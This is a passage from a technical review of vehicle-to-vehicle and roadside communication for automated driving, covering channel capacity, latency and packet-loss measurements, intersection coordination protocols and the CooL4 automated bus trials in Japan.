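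The prototype's messages were even further from fitting in the channel. The prototype wrote its paths in JSON, a text format, which made each message 60 kilobytes long. At ten messages a second, one stream would take 4.8 Mbit/s, or 80% of the channel, and carry only a third of one car's traffic. Hirata and colleagues ran their simulation over a wired network, so the message size did not affect their results.

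Later measurements suggest that the JSON path would have been too slow over the air. For *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) fitted three cars and a roadside unit in California with commercial C-V2X radios and timed the transfer of learned features for cooperative perception. The method that sent the least data needed 59.5 kilobytes from each sender, almost exactly the size of the JSON path. One such transfer took 298 ms, three times the interval between messages.

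The method that sent the most data needed 10 megabytes from each sender, and one transfer took over a minute. With three senders and no limit on the radio link, it scored 75 out of 100 for detecting cars. With the measured link, it scored 23, about the same as a car using only its own sensors, because the traffic had moved long before the data arrived.

### Larger messages over 5G

Mobile networks can carry more data. For *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) put 14 sensor stations on light poles at the University of Waterloo in Canada and connected them to a cloud server through a commercial 5G network. They measured the one-way delay from pole to server for three kinds of data.

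| Data sent by each pole | Size | Average delay | 95% arrive within | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | 1–2 KB | 24 ms | 38 ms | 0% |
| Lidar points without the ground | 30–40 KB | 44 ms | 65 ms | 0% |
| Two compressed images | 500–600 KB | 2,190 ms | 4,266 ms | 64% |

The network handled lidar data in amounts that would strain a direct radio channel, but it failed badly with images. Sending two images ten times a second would require roughly 44 Mbit/s from each pole. Transmitting from the poles was also easier than transmitting from cars, because the poles stand still and use industrial modems 7.5 m above the ground.

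Weather made little difference to the average delay, and the time of day made slightly more. Messages of 1 to 12 kilobytes took about 28 ms on average at night and 32 ms during the day. Weather had a larger effect on the share of messages that took longer than 100 ms, which was 0.42% on busy snowy days and 0.16% on busy clear days. At ten messages a second, each pole would send about one such message every 24 seconds on busy snowy days.

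A server that combines data from eight poles is held up more often, since one late message can delay the whole picture. Ning and colleagues had the server keep a running estimate of each pole's delay and stop waiting after the slowest pole's average delay plus two standard deviations, typically about 56 ms. A Kalman filter then predicted the missing pole's data. In a test with recorded delays, the method mainly shortened the longest waits. The slowest 1% of pictures took at least 57 ms, compared with 76 ms when the server waited for every pole. The average time fell only from 44 to 42 ms, and the position error stayed at about 0.19 m.

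These delays cover only the trip to the server. Processing at the pole took another 52 ms, and the result still has to reach the car. If the return trip also took 24 ms, an object list would be about 100 ms old on arrival, compared with 37 ms over the direct link in Tokyo. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than a meter in the extra time, a distance that matters for emergency braking but hardly for choosing an approach speed.

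### When the channel fills up

Mobile operators control who transmits and when, but cars sharing an 802.11p channel have to limit their own transmissions. Each radio measures the channel busy ratio, the share of time during which it detects transmissions. When the ratio exceeds certain thresholds, congestion control makes the radio send messages less often, so fewer transmissions collide but neighboring cars get less frequent updates.

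Arockiasamy and Vinel tested whether ordinary traffic would trigger congestion control. They used drone recordings of over 110,000 vehicles on German highways and 8,000 at urban intersections to simulate every vehicle sending CAMs. The average busy ratio stayed below 10% everywhere. The highest peak on a highway was about 8%, with 78 vehicles present, and congestion control never held back a message there. At the intersections, congestion control hardly affected senders, but receivers discarded about 3% of messages during short bursts.

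The real load would probably be higher. The recorded highway sections are only about 420 m long, and a radio also picks up traffic beyond both ends. More importantly, the vehicles sent only CAMs of 85 or 285 bytes. If the same 78 vehicles each broadcast a 1,460-byte path ten times a second, they would produce 9.1 Mbit/s, one and a half times the capacity of a 6 Mbit/s channel. At one path a second, they would produce 0.9 Mbit/s, or 15% of capacity. Basic awareness messages thus leave most of the channel free, but frequent path sharing would overload it in dense traffic. The one-second exchange that Okada and Omae chose in 2016 still makes sense.

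### Choosing what is worth sending

Senders can also save capacity by leaving out what the receiver does not need. Under the simplest rules, a sender checks only its own list of objects and skips those that have barely moved or that other senders have just reported. Some methods rank objects by the risk of an accident. AutoCast, a system from 2022, uses the positions of vehicles to calculate whether each neighbor can see an object and whether the object matters for that neighbor's path. This calculation needs a model of the neighbor's sensors, and the model may be wrong.

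Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, avoid this estimate by using what each car has already reported. A roadside server collects CAMs and CPMs from all the vehicles in its area, then does the following for each car:

1. It lists the known objects near the car.
2. It removes those that the car has included in its own CPMs.
3. For each remaining object, it assumes that both parties keep their speed and direction, and calculates how close they will come within the next ten seconds.
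4. If the distance is less than 5 m, it sends the car the object's position, speed, heading and size.

The server sends no warning or command. The car adds the object to its Local Dynamic Map and reacts as if its own sensors had found it.

Wang and colleagues simulated a merge with a building between the two lanes and recorded how much time remained before the vehicles' closest approach at the tightest moment of each encounter. Without help, the median was at most 0.08 s at speeds from 40 to 120 km/h. With help, it was 5.2 s at 100 km/h and 3.8 s at 120 km/h.

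That is strong evidence for telling a car about a hidden vehicle, but it shows little about how well the method selects which objects to send. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with sending every nearby object, so the saving in radio capacity is unknown. The method also assumes that a car hasn't seen any object it doesn't report. A car may detect a cyclist but leave him out of its CPM to save capacity, and the server then needlessly sends his position back to the car. It is more dangerous when the car reports the cyclist and then loses sight of him behind a truck, because the server may assume for a while that the car still knows where he is.

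### Losing one message or several

Requirements for safety messages are strict. *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication* (2022) cites a maximum delay of 20 ms and a delivery rate above 99% for detecting an imminent crash. *Enhancing 5G V2X Mode 2 for Sporadic Traffic* (2025) uses a limit of 10 ms for warnings and allows up to 10% loss at low levels of automation and 0.1% at high levels. The difference between 10 and 20 ms is small compared with the total delay of 179 ms in Tokyo. The difference between 10% and 0.1% loss can matter much more, depending on how the losses are spread over time.

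If each message has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the sender transmits ten times a second, such a gap would occur about every two minutes.

In practice, messages are lost in bursts. A truck that blocks the signal will probably still block it a tenth of a second later. On the sidelink, if two cars pick the same transmission slot, their messages can keep colliding until one of them changes slot. A building may also prevent two cars on crossing roads from detecting each other's signals, so that they transmit at the same time to a receiver at the corner. Suppose that 10% of messages are lost overall, but that after one loss the next message fails 70% of the time. The chance of losing three in a row is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in twenty, compared with one in a thousand if losses were independent.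 The average loss rate is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of safety by itself.

### Age of information

A better measure is the age of information, which is the time since the sensor took the newest reading that the receiver holds. If that reading was taken at time u, its age at time t is t − u. The age rises steadily between updates and drops whenever a newer reading arrives. It combines delay, message rate and loss in a single number, which the receiver can calculate from the reading's timestamp if its clock agrees with the sensor's.

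With the Tokyo figures, a reading is 37 ms old when it arrives. If a new reading arrives every 100 ms, the age rises to 137 ms before each update and averages 87 ms. If messages are lost independently, the average age is d + T(1/q − ½), where d is the delay, T the interval between messages and q the share that arrives. Losing 10% of messages raises the average only to 98 ms, but three losses in a row let the age reach 437 ms, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 6 m.

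The formula also shows why sending often protects against loss. Wang and colleagues dropped up to 80% of the server's messages at random. Cars kept almost all of the benefit when the server checked for missing objects ten times a second, but lost most of it at 100 and 120 km/h when the server checked once a second. With an 80% loss, a message needs five attempts on average to get through. That takes about half a second at the higher rate and five seconds at the lower one, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 139 m. Bursts of loss would weaken this protection, since all ten attempts within a second may fail.

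The age of received information also grows with distance. In Arockiasamy and Vinel's simulation, vehicles at intersections produced a CAM every 0.29 to 0.41 s on average. Receivers less than 50 m away got them at about that rate, but between 50 and 150 m the average gap was 0.43 to 0.68 s. On highways, the average gap reached 0.8 to 1.0 s beyond 200 m. The delivery rate averaged over all distances was still at least 94% at every site, so that average doesn't show how weak the links are at long range.

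### Measurements on the street

Simulated radio range can differ a lot from the range on a real street, so each site needs its own measurements. Tsukada, Javanmardi and their colleagues built AVVV, the Autonomous Vehicle V2X Visualiser, for the automated bus in Kashiwa-no-ha. It compares what a roadside unit sent with what the vehicle received, and reports latency, signal strength, packet loss and jitter, which is the variation in latency. Because it follows the European CPM standard, groups in different cities can compare their results. The tool is open source, and its sample data come from a vehicle that circled the university's Kashiwa campus while a roadside unit broadcast its detections.

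*Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (Savarese, Cauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in Modena, Italy, of three ITS-G5 roadside units mounted on one pole while a car drove around the surrounding streets. The unit with a built-in antenna received the car's messages reliably up to about 175 m away, and an otherwise identical unit with external antennas reached about 300 m. A commercial unit covered the largest area. When the car was parked near the pole, the radio delay was only 1 to 4 ms, depending on how densely the radio packed its data. The researchers' own two units lost more messages in side streets, where buildings and trees blocked the line of sight.

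Wu and colleagues measured much heavier losses in California. Even when they cut the data to what the channel could carry, 38% of packets failed to arrive, and the average delay was 31 ms. These results fall far short of both sets of requirements. Part of the loss may be due to an unusually crowded channel, because in the group's general radio tests each of the four stations tried to send 5 Mbit/s at once. Cars that exchange short object lists would load the channel far less.

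The result from Modena's side streets is more worrying for a blind corner, because the building that hides the van from the car also weakens the van's radio signal. Direct messages between the two are therefore least reliable where they would help most. A roadside unit on the corner avoids much of this problem if its antenna has a clear line of sight down both roads. An antenna with a longer range also gives the car more chances to receive a message before it has to brake.

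## How do vehicles settle who goes first?

Suppose every message arrives on time, so the car and the van at the blind corner each have the other's plan. Both plans lead to the meeting point in about three seconds. The vehicles collide if neither slows down, and if both do, they lose the time that the messages could have saved.

Okada and Omae leave the choice to the vehicles, which read one another's plans from the common store, and report smoother traffic than when automated vehicles plan from sensor data alone. But each vehicle also needs a rule for who should yield when two plans conflict, and a 2021 simulation by Hirata and colleagues shows how much depends on that rule.

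### From a trajectory to a future path

The simulated cars ran Autoware, the open-source driving program. Autoware plans a trajectory, which is a list of places with a speed at each. Speeds alone make it hard to check whether two cars will be in the same place at the same time, so Hirata and colleagues convert the trajectory into a future path, a list of places with the time at which the car expects to reach each one. The arrival time at point n is

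t_n = t_0 + Σ (x_k − x_{k−1}) / v_k, summed from k = 1 to n,

where t_0 is the current time, x_k is the position of point k along the path and v_k is the speed on the stretch leading to it. Each term is a distance divided by a speed. If a car plans to drive 20 m at 10 m/s and then 13 m at 6.5 m/s, it will reach the end of the 33 m after 2 + 2 = 4 seconds. At zero speed the time would be infinite, so a path cannot extend beyond a planned stop.

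Each car broadcasts its future path, and a roadside unit collects the paths in a reservation table. It handles each new one as follows:

1. It compares the path with those already in the table. If the two paths come within 2.8 m of each other (about a car's width) in the next five seconds, it counts a conflict.
2. If there is a conflict, it puts the new car into slow mode and sends it a target speed of zero. The car brakes smoothly until the path it would prefer no longer conflicts, which may happen before it stops. Meanwhile, the slowed car has no entry in the table.
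3. If there is no conflict in the next ten seconds and the car is approaching the intersection, the unit puts it into fast mode. The car accelerates towards the speed limit, 50 km/h in the simulation, until it has crossed.
4. Otherwise, the car follows its own plan.

The roadside unit changes only the car's speed along the path and leaves the steering to the car.

### Why sharing plans did not help

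Hirata and colleagues simulated two cars meeting at a blind intersection. They ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions, always using the wired network. The table shows the average time each car took to pass.

| | No communication | Paths shared | Paths shared, with roadside coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 31.0 s | 38.0 s | 23.9 s |
| Car B | 42.0 s | 36.3 s | 30.2 s |
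| Mean | 36.5 s | 37.2 s | 27.1 s |

Without communication, car A always went first, and car B stopped 5 m before the intersection to let it through. When the cars shared their planned paths, each treated the other's path as an obstacle and braked for it. Both slowed down earlier than before, and car B went first in four of the ten runs. Sharing therefore mostly moved the delay from car B to car A. The average delay rose by 0.7 s, which means little with ten runs and such variable results. There was no sign of a benefit.

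The coordinator removed this symmetry. The car whose path reached the table first sped up, the other slowed down early, and neither had to stop. Which car went first depended on small differences in when the researchers started the programs.

Settling the order explains only part of the time saved. Car A went first in every run without communication, so the coordinator had no wait to remove, yet the car was 7 s faster with communication. Most of that gain probably came from fast mode, which let it approach a blind intersection at up to 50 km/h.

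Fast mode would be dangerous on a real street because the table lists only cars that send their paths. A cyclist without a radio has no entry, so the roadside unit could instruct a car to accelerate towards the cyclist. Hirata and colleagues suggest adding predicted paths for the pedestrians, cyclists and unconnected cars that roadside sensors detect. They also planned tests over radio and in the field. Other groups have since run coordinators with model cars over wireless links, and Mizdrak and colleagues have tried roadside planning with full-size cars in Braunschweig.

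### Four ways to decide

Engineers have developed four main ways to settle the order:

| Method | Who or what sets the order | When a vehicle that must wait can go |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Traffic law or another common rule | When it finds a gap |
| Negotiation | The vehicles involved | When another vehicle accepts its request |
| Space-time reservation | The vehicles, through claims on stretches of road | When no other claim covers the same place and time |
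| Central intersection manager | A roadside or remote computer | When its assigned time comes |

Fixed priority rules need no messages, and human drivers already know them. But they don't always settle who goes first. If four cars arrive together at a crossing where each must yield to the car on its right, none of them has priority. The rules can also waste time. A car turning left across dense oncoming traffic may wait for minutes and hold up everyone behind it, although one oncoming driver could let it through by slowing slightly.

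Negotiation can start from these rules and allow exceptions. In the scheme ETSI describes, every vehicle regularly broadcasts the path it is following. A vehicle that would prefer a different path, but is blocked by a vehicle with priority, also broadcasts the preferred path as a request. The vehicle with priority can agree by changing its plan, but it does not have to. If it keeps its plan, the requesting vehicle must adapt.

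Two vehicles may still differ on whether there is a conflict. A car joining a highway might accept a time to collision of less than one second, while the car already there requires more than one second. The joining car then detects no conflict and has no reason to yield. Under ETSI's rule, both vehicles fall back if a conflict persists, usually by slowing down. The same mutual braking caused delays in the simulation, but here it is a last resort.

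ETSI also describes an optional "cooperation cost", which a vehicle can share to show others how much a path would help or inconvenience it. The scale runs from −1, for the best path the vehicle could drive if everyone else made way, to +1, for the largest sacrifice it would make for another. There is no standard formula. Suppose two makers both measure delay and interpolate linearly, but one accepts up to four seconds of delay and the other up to two. A one-second delay then has a cooperation cost of −0.5 for the first maker's vehicle and 0 for the second's. Vehicles can use these values to find others willing to cooperate, but the values are too subjective to show which arrangement causes the least inconvenience overall.

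### A negotiation step by step

Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, simulate a full negotiation for a lane change on a highway:

1. All vehicles broadcast their planned paths at least once a second.
2. A car that wants to change lanes predicts whether another vehicle could make room by braking at 2 m/s² for one second. Compared with holding its speed, this would put the other vehicle 9 m further back after five seconds. If that is enough, the car sends a request every 100 ms.
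3. The other vehicle accepts with a response message. To refuse, it simply sends its next ordinary message with its plan unchanged. The request expires after 500 ms.
4. Once the car has confirmed the agreement, the other vehicle brakes, and both keep sending messages every 100 ms to show that the maneuver is still under way.
5. The car changes lanes when the gap is large enough and the move is safe. If it hasn't done so within three seconds of the planned finish, the arrangement ends.

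Neither the European nor the American standardization work specifies how a car should choose its partner. Most studies assume that it asks the vehicle immediately behind it in the target lane. When the simulated cars could also ask vehicles further back, 20 to 30% of the negotiations involved the second vehicle, only about 0.5% the third and none the fourth. The success rate stayed about the same, so the cars completed more lane changes. Considering more than two possible partners therefore adds very little.

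In the earlier simulation by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, sharing intentions raised the success rate from 57% to 85%, mainly by preventing agreements that would not have worked. Failed attempts fell from 3.1 to 0.7 per vehicle per hour, while successful lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4. In denser traffic, failures fell from 5.2 to 1.6 and successes rose from 5.1 to 6.2. Preventing failed attempts is useful because another vehicle may brake unnecessarily during one.

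Both simulations leave out the harder case of overlapping negotiations. In the earlier one, no car could start a negotiation within 500 m of one already under way. At 25 vehicles per kilometer in each of three lanes, this allows one negotiation at a time among about 75 vehicles travelling in the same direction. Real traffic would need either a similar limit or a way to keep one agreement from disrupting another.

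### The unfinished message standard

ETSI's 2024 study compared five possible formats for the maneuver coordination message (MCM), including designs from French, German and EU-funded projects, to prepare for a European standard. That standard, TS 103 561, is still unfinished. *When Cooperation Should End* (2026), a paper on cancelling agreed maneuvers, cites draft 0.0.9 from January 2025, and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues still described standardization as under way in June 2026.

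The United States has had a published protocol for longer. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines messages and procedures for coordination between vehicles. ETSI's study also covers proposals from roadside units and control centers. *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers* had already proposed a version of the MCM in 2019 that would work with or without roadside equipment.

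Researchers have begun work before the text is final. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) tests maneuver coordination messages (MCMs) in a controlled real-world setting. Vehicles decide who goes first by priority, and the messages also include the paths of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. In *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios*, an automated car on a highway receives a message that another vehicle intends to cut in, and slows down to open a gap. *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) uses implicit agreement, in which vehicles coordinate through the plans they broadcast.

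These projects show that the basic exchange can work, but not that cars from different makers could negotiate with one another. That would require both a common message format and common behavior. ETSI notes that two vehicles may support the same message but carry out the maneuver differently.

### Reserving a piece of road

A reservation simplifies the negotiation because vehicles agree only on who may occupy a given area during a given period, rather than on complete paths. In the decentralized version, vehicles exchange these claims directly. Hirata and colleagues describe a space-time reservation protocol that other researchers tested in the field for lane changes and later extended to intersections, overtaking and roundabouts.

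In the centralized version, each vehicle arranges its crossing with an intersection manager. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a well-known system like this in 2008. A recent example is Moveover, which Farina and colleagues use for their model cars. It divides the intersection into conflict zones that only one vehicle may occupy at a time. Each approach has a negotiation zone, where a vehicle must obtain its reservation. The vehicle proposes when it will enter and leave each conflict zone, and the controller replies with the times it can allow. If the proposal fits those times, the controller records it. Otherwise, the vehicle calculates a later crossing and tries again.

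The car and the van at the blind corner can illustrate the method. The van is 24 m from the meeting point at 8 m/s, and the car is 33 m away at 11.1 m/s. Suppose that the conflict zone extends 2 m on either side of the meeting point, and that the van is 6 m long and the car 4.5 m. The van's front enters the zone after (24 − 2)/8 = 2.75 s, and its rear leaves after (24 + 2 + 6)/8 = 4.0 s. The van was the first to enter its negotiation zone, so the controller has already recorded these times. With a safety margin of half a second, the exchange with the car goes as follows:

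| Step | Enters the zone | Leaves the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Van's reservation | 2.75 s | 4.0 s |
| Car's first proposal | 2.8 s | 3.6 s |
| Controller's reply to the car | 4.5 s or later | – |
| Car's second proposal, accepted | 4.5 s | 5.9 s |

To keep the new time, the car can brake at 3 m/s² for 1.7 s and continue at 21 km/h without stopping. If the two had settled the order four seconds earlier, the car could have braked at only 1 m/s² for 2.7 s and continued at 30 km/h. Agreeing earlier allows gentler braking but depends on a longer forecast.

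The reservation also makes the car briefly depend on the van. The car is due to enter the zone 4.5 s after the start, half a second after the van leaves. This margin covers small timing errors, but not a van that breaks down in the zone. At 21 km/h, the car needs about 7 m to stop, so after 3.3 s it can no longer stop before the zone. If the van breaks down between 3.3 s and 4.0 s, the car cannot avoid entering while the van is still there. To avoid this risk at the same speed, the car would have to enter at 5.2 s.

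### Deadlock and fairness

Reservations can create a deadlock if vehicles claim space bit by bit. Suppose four cars are going straight from four directions through an intersection divided into quarters. Each enters the nearest quarter and then needs the one that the next car occupies, so nobody can move. Moveover avoids this by requiring a car to reserve every conflict zone on its route before it enters.

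A negotiation could also continue indefinitely, with each proposal leading to another refusal. Farina and colleagues prevent this by letting only one vehicle negotiate at a time and allowing the controller only to delay that vehicle. Each new proposal must therefore be later than the last, so the vehicle eventually reaches a free period. If it runs out of road before then, or would have to cross too slowly, the system switches to a backup mode based on ordinary right of way.

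Moveover schedules vehicles in the order they enter the negotiation zones. This is simple, and no vehicle can wait forever while later arrivals pass it. But it isn't always efficient. In the example above, the car loses 1.7 s by waiting for the van. If the car went first, the van would lose only 1.3 s. A controller that minimizes total delay would therefore reverse the order. If it counted delay per person instead of per vehicle, it would also let a bus with forty passengers go first.

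Minimizing total delay can also be unfair. Where a busy road meets a quiet one, letting a single car cross from the quiet road may delay several others no matter when it goes. A controller that considers only total delay could keep that car waiting until the traffic on the busy road clears. To prevent this, the controller needs a limit on individual waiting times or a penalty that rises steeply the longer a car waits.

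Even "first come, first served" depends on what counts as coming first. In Hirata's simulation, the car whose message reached the table first won. Under a similar ETSI rule, when two vehicles have an equal right to enter the same gap, the first to broadcast its intention gets it. Under these rules, a car that has a better antenna or plans further ahead would tend to win. Moveover's fixed negotiation zones largely remove this advantage, because a car cannot join the queue until it reaches a marked place on the road. A vehicle could still gain priority by lying about its position.

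### Computing the order

Checking reservations takes little computing power. *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports how long a roadside computer took to manage five model cars. Detecting the cars with lidar took 31.6 ms on average. Identifying the human-driven car and setting the cars' speeds took a combined 0.2 ms, and never more than 1.1 ms. Fifty cars would mean comparing 1,225 pairs instead of 10, but such simple checks should still be manageable.

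Finding the best order is much harder than serving cars by arrival, which means checking only one order. Five cars can cross one at a time in 120 different orders, and ten cars in more than 3.6 million. Planners can search without trying every order, and some assign priorities first, then let each vehicle plan around those with higher priority. *Cooperatively Interacting Vehicles* (Stiller, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) includes this approach among the ways to make joint planning less complex. Its result depends on how well the priorities suit the traffic.

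Machine learning can also speed up decisions about who goes first, because most of the computing happens during training. In reinforcement learning, simulated vehicles try many actions and receive rewards for results such as crossing quickly and penalties for results such as collisions. Over many runs, a neural network learns a policy, which maps the traffic situation to an action. Developers can also train policies on recordings of skilled drivers, from which software infers what the drivers were trying to achieve.

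Stiller and colleagues' book includes work on learned policies that improve both efficiency and equity at intersections where automated and human-driven vehicles mix. The equity has to come from the training, because a policy rewarded only for total traffic flow can leave a lone car waiting on the side road. A learned policy also isn't guaranteed to avoid collisions in situations unlike those in its training. One solution is to have the policy suggest the order and a conventional reservation check reject any overlap. That would preserve much of the flexibility, but the check depends on accurate predictions of what each vehicle will do.

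### Drivers who reserve nothing

A human driver without a radio can't make proposals or receive replies, so Bae and colleagues give such a driver the highest priority. They built a one-fifteenth-scale model of a four-way intersection at KAIST, a university in South Korea. A roadside lidar detects all the cars, and a computer removes every detection that matches a position a connected car has reported. Any remaining detection may be a human-driven car.

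The roadside computer predicts every route that the human-driven car could take, assumes that it will drive at the maximum speed, and keeps the connected cars out of its way. In one test with four connected cars, the human-driven car could go straight or turn left, so the connected cars all stopped. After 3.8 s, its position ruled out going straight. By 7.4 s, it had completed its turn and the computer was letting the others through again.

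This is cautious, but one driver kept everyone else out of the junction for about six seconds. If a large share of cars had no radio, the connected cars would spend much of their time waiting, and their owners would have a reason to switch the radio off. The filter removes false detections by discarding any detection more than 13.5 cm (about 2 m at full size) from the last known position of a human-driven car. However, the published procedure does not specify how a new human-driven car first gets onto the list.

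ETSI describes another approach, which lets a driver without a radio benefit from cooperation. A roadside camera detects the turn signal of a car waiting to turn left. The roadside unit then sends a request to slow down to an oncoming car that has a radio, and the waiting driver turns when the gap is large enough. However, another human driver may take the gap first without breaking any agreement.

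Both methods depend on detecting the human-driven car. Where the roadside sensors have a poor view, an intersection manager has to fall back on the rules human drivers follow, such as traffic lights or right of way, and much of the benefit disappears.

### Tests with model cars

Model cars let researchers test coordination among several moving vehicles at little risk. Farina and colleagues ran four one-tenth-scale cars on a figure-eight track at up to 1 m/s. Two always went straight at the crossing, one turned right and one turned left. The cars located themselves with lidar and exchanged messages with the controller over a 5.9 GHz radio link. They drove for more than an hour without a collision, until a battery ran out. Previous field trials of intersection coordination had typically involved two or three vehicles and a single crossing, so this longer run is useful evidence that the positioning,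 radio link and controller can work together.

Bae and colleagues tested five connected cars as well as the mixed group of four and one. Their coordinator sets speeds instead of recording time slots. It first assigns each car the maximum speed of 0.5 m/s and predicts the next three seconds. If a car's predicted space overlaps that of a higher-priority car, the coordinator slows the lower-priority car in steps of 0.1 m/s until the conflict disappears. With five connected cars, two on compatible routes kept their full speed while a third slowed to 0.4 m/s.

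The mixed test also showed the value of having two sources of information. At one moment the lidar missed a connected car and detected another that did not exist. The missed car caused no trouble because it had already sent its position to the computer, and the filter removed the false detection.

These experiments are better evidence for the software than for safety on the road. At one-tenth scale, 1 m/s corresponds to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. A model car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed stops within 12.5 cm, equivalent to 1.25 m at full size. A real car braking equally hard from 36 km/h needs 12.5 m. A late message is therefore much less likely to cause a crash on the model track. Bae and colleagues also located their connected cars with a motion-capture system, which removes most of the position error that real cars would have. Neither group reports how much time the cars saved compared with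 traffic lights or ordinary right of way.

### Who should keep the decision?

The main argument for letting each vehicle decide is that it is responsible for acting safely, even when the radio fails, and has the most direct information about its own brakes, load and surroundings. ETSI considers one-way advice from the roadside, with each vehicle responsible for its own driving, to have the lowest safety risk and the least demanding requirements. This arrangement works for requests such as slowing down, which rarely put a car in danger, but not for plans that require smaller safety distances, because each car would then depend on the others to do their part. Vehicles that decide for themselves can also cooperate on most roads, which have no roadside equipment.

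A coordinator gives all vehicles instructions from one plan. It can break a tie, protect a driver on a side road from endless waiting and account for people its sensors detect. It can also consider the whole intersection, whereas two vehicles may reach an agreement that suits them but delays a third. But it also creates a common point of failure. In Farina's tests, when one car triggered the backup mode, all the cars stopped. Stopping every car is acceptable on a model track, but a busy junction would need a better fallback.

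Vehicle makers may object more to giving up control of their cars than to any technical weakness. Hirata and colleagues expect it would be hard to get makers' consent for a roadside unit that takes over a car's speed. A maker would have to trust equipment it neither designed nor maintains, and might still be held responsible for a crash. Hirata and colleagues suggest starting in places such as factories, where one operator manages both the vehicles and the roadside unit.

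ETSI leaves the vehicle responsible for carrying out even mandatory instructions. It outlines a scale of reasons for such instructions, from police interception and safety to traffic management and priority for buses. A vehicle could decline most of these instructions if it judged them inappropriate, but it might have to record why.

Carmakers may find Moveover's division of work easier to accept. The controller decides only when a car may occupy each part of the intersection, and the car calculates how to drive there within its own limits. The controller therefore sets the order, which the vehicles cannot safely decide independently, while each car keeps control of its steering and brakes. The car can still refuse a time it cannot meet. But it has to rely on other vehicles keeping to their times, which requires a lot of trust when it enters the intersection half a second after another leaves.

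## What have trials shown when vehicles receive information but keep the decision?

In most road trials so far, roadside equipment or another vehicle has reported what it detected, and the receiving vehicle has decided what to do. Japan's CooL4 (Cooperative Level 4) project built a passenger service this way. From 2021 to March 2026, six institutions led by the University of Tokyo developed an automated shuttle bus that links the railway station in Kashiwa-no-ha, a district outside Tokyo, with a university campus.

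### Where the bus needed help

According to CooL4, an automated bus had carried passengers on this route since 2019, but only at Level 2, with a driver supervising. Records of when drivers took over gave the project a starting point. METI's *無人自動運転等の CASE 対応に向けた実証・支援事業* (2023), a project report for Japan's economy ministry, lists six such situations:

- A large vehicle passed through an intersection.
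- A cyclist squeezed past on the left.
- An emergency vehicle approached from behind.
- Another bus pulled out from a stop.
- The bus came to a crosswalk without signals.
- People were working on the road.

The report attributes these problems largely to the bus being unable, at first, to predict what another road user will do. Later, it may have few options left, for instance if it has already moved into the opposite lane to pass a parked vehicle. Sensors along the route could give it earlier notice. Carmakers and equipment makers told the project that the need was greatest at intersections with signals, then at intersections without them, and then around parked vehicles.

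METI (2023) also describes the first road tests, which still used a Level 2 bus. Roadside equipment sent the bus the color and timing of the traffic lights, the positions of pedestrians who were crossing or might cross, and warnings of vehicles approaching from 100 m away. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers that distance in about seven seconds.

### The right-turn rule

Traffic in Japan keeps left, so a right turn takes the bus across the oncoming lane and then over a crosswalk. CooL4's evaluation team studied this maneuver at the Kagaku-keisatsu-ken West intersection. By default, the bus turns at 3 km/h. A roadside unit sends it a list of detected objects, and software on the bus checks whether any of them are inside five danger zones drawn on the map. If the zones are empty, the bus turns at 12 km/h. If a pedestrian or cyclist enters one of the relevant zones during the approach, the target speed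 drops back to 3 km/h.

Stopping distance explains the large difference between the two speeds. With a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², which standing passengers can tolerate, the bus needs about 0.6 m to stop from 3 km/h and 4.4 m from 12 km/h. At the lower speed, it can respond to almost anyone its own sensors detect in front of it.

The roadside data can therefore only make the bus faster than its default. If no data arrive, the bus loses time but keeps its usual caution. A false report that the zones are empty would be more dangerous than missing data. Nagoya University (2025), a partner in the project, points out that many trials share only lists of objects. CooL4's roadside units also send "free space", the areas they have confirmed contain no objects. This serves the same purpose as the perception regions in a collective perception message (CPM). The partners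 tested these units at Kashiwa-no-ha and in two other districts, Kozoji and Keihanna.

### 1,133 simulated turns

Tsukada, Javanmardi and their team simulated the turn 1,133 times to find out how much time the rule saves. They compared four levels of pedestrian and cyclist traffic, each with and without roadside data, averaging about 140 turns per combination.

The team based the simulated pedestrians and cyclists on 12-hour counts at the real intersection and spread them over 14 paths. Arrivals followed a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new arrival in the next second does not depend on when the last one came. This produces irregular clusters and gaps, as in real traffic. The team also varied the bus's starting position to spread its arrivals evenly over the 90-second signal cycle. Otherwise, the result might have depended on whether the bus arrived early or late in the green phase.

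| Pedestrians and cyclists | Passing time without roadside data | Passing time with roadside data | Reduction in vehicles blocked behind the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 26 s | 12 s | 85% |
| Low density | about 26 s | 18 s | 51% |
| Normal density | about 26 s | 21.5 s | 38% |
| Always in the danger zone | about 26 s | about 26 s | – |

Vehicles count as blocked if they miss the green light because they are behind the bus. In one simulated comparison, only one following car made the turn behind the slow bus, compared with three or four behind the faster one. With vehicle traffic doubled to 3.88 vehicles a minute, the share of blocked vehicles fell by only 23%, but this was the largest reduction in absolute numbers because many more vehicles had been blocked to begin with.

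The times also allow a rough estimate of how often the bus could use the higher speed. If each turn takes either 12 s or 26 s, an average of 21.5 s means that about 32% of turns were fast, compared with 57% at low density. If people arrive as a Poisson process, the chance that nobody appears during the relevant period is e^(−n), where n is the average number of people who would appear. The two shares correspond to n = 1.1 and n = 0.6, respectively. At a busier crossing with n = 3, only 5% of turns would be fast, and the average saving would be 0.7 s.

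The saving is therefore largest at crossings with few pedestrians, but a safety benefit would probably be largest at busy ones. Real pedestrians also tend to arrive in groups, for example from a train. Grouping leaves longer gaps for the same number of people, so the simulation may understate the saving.

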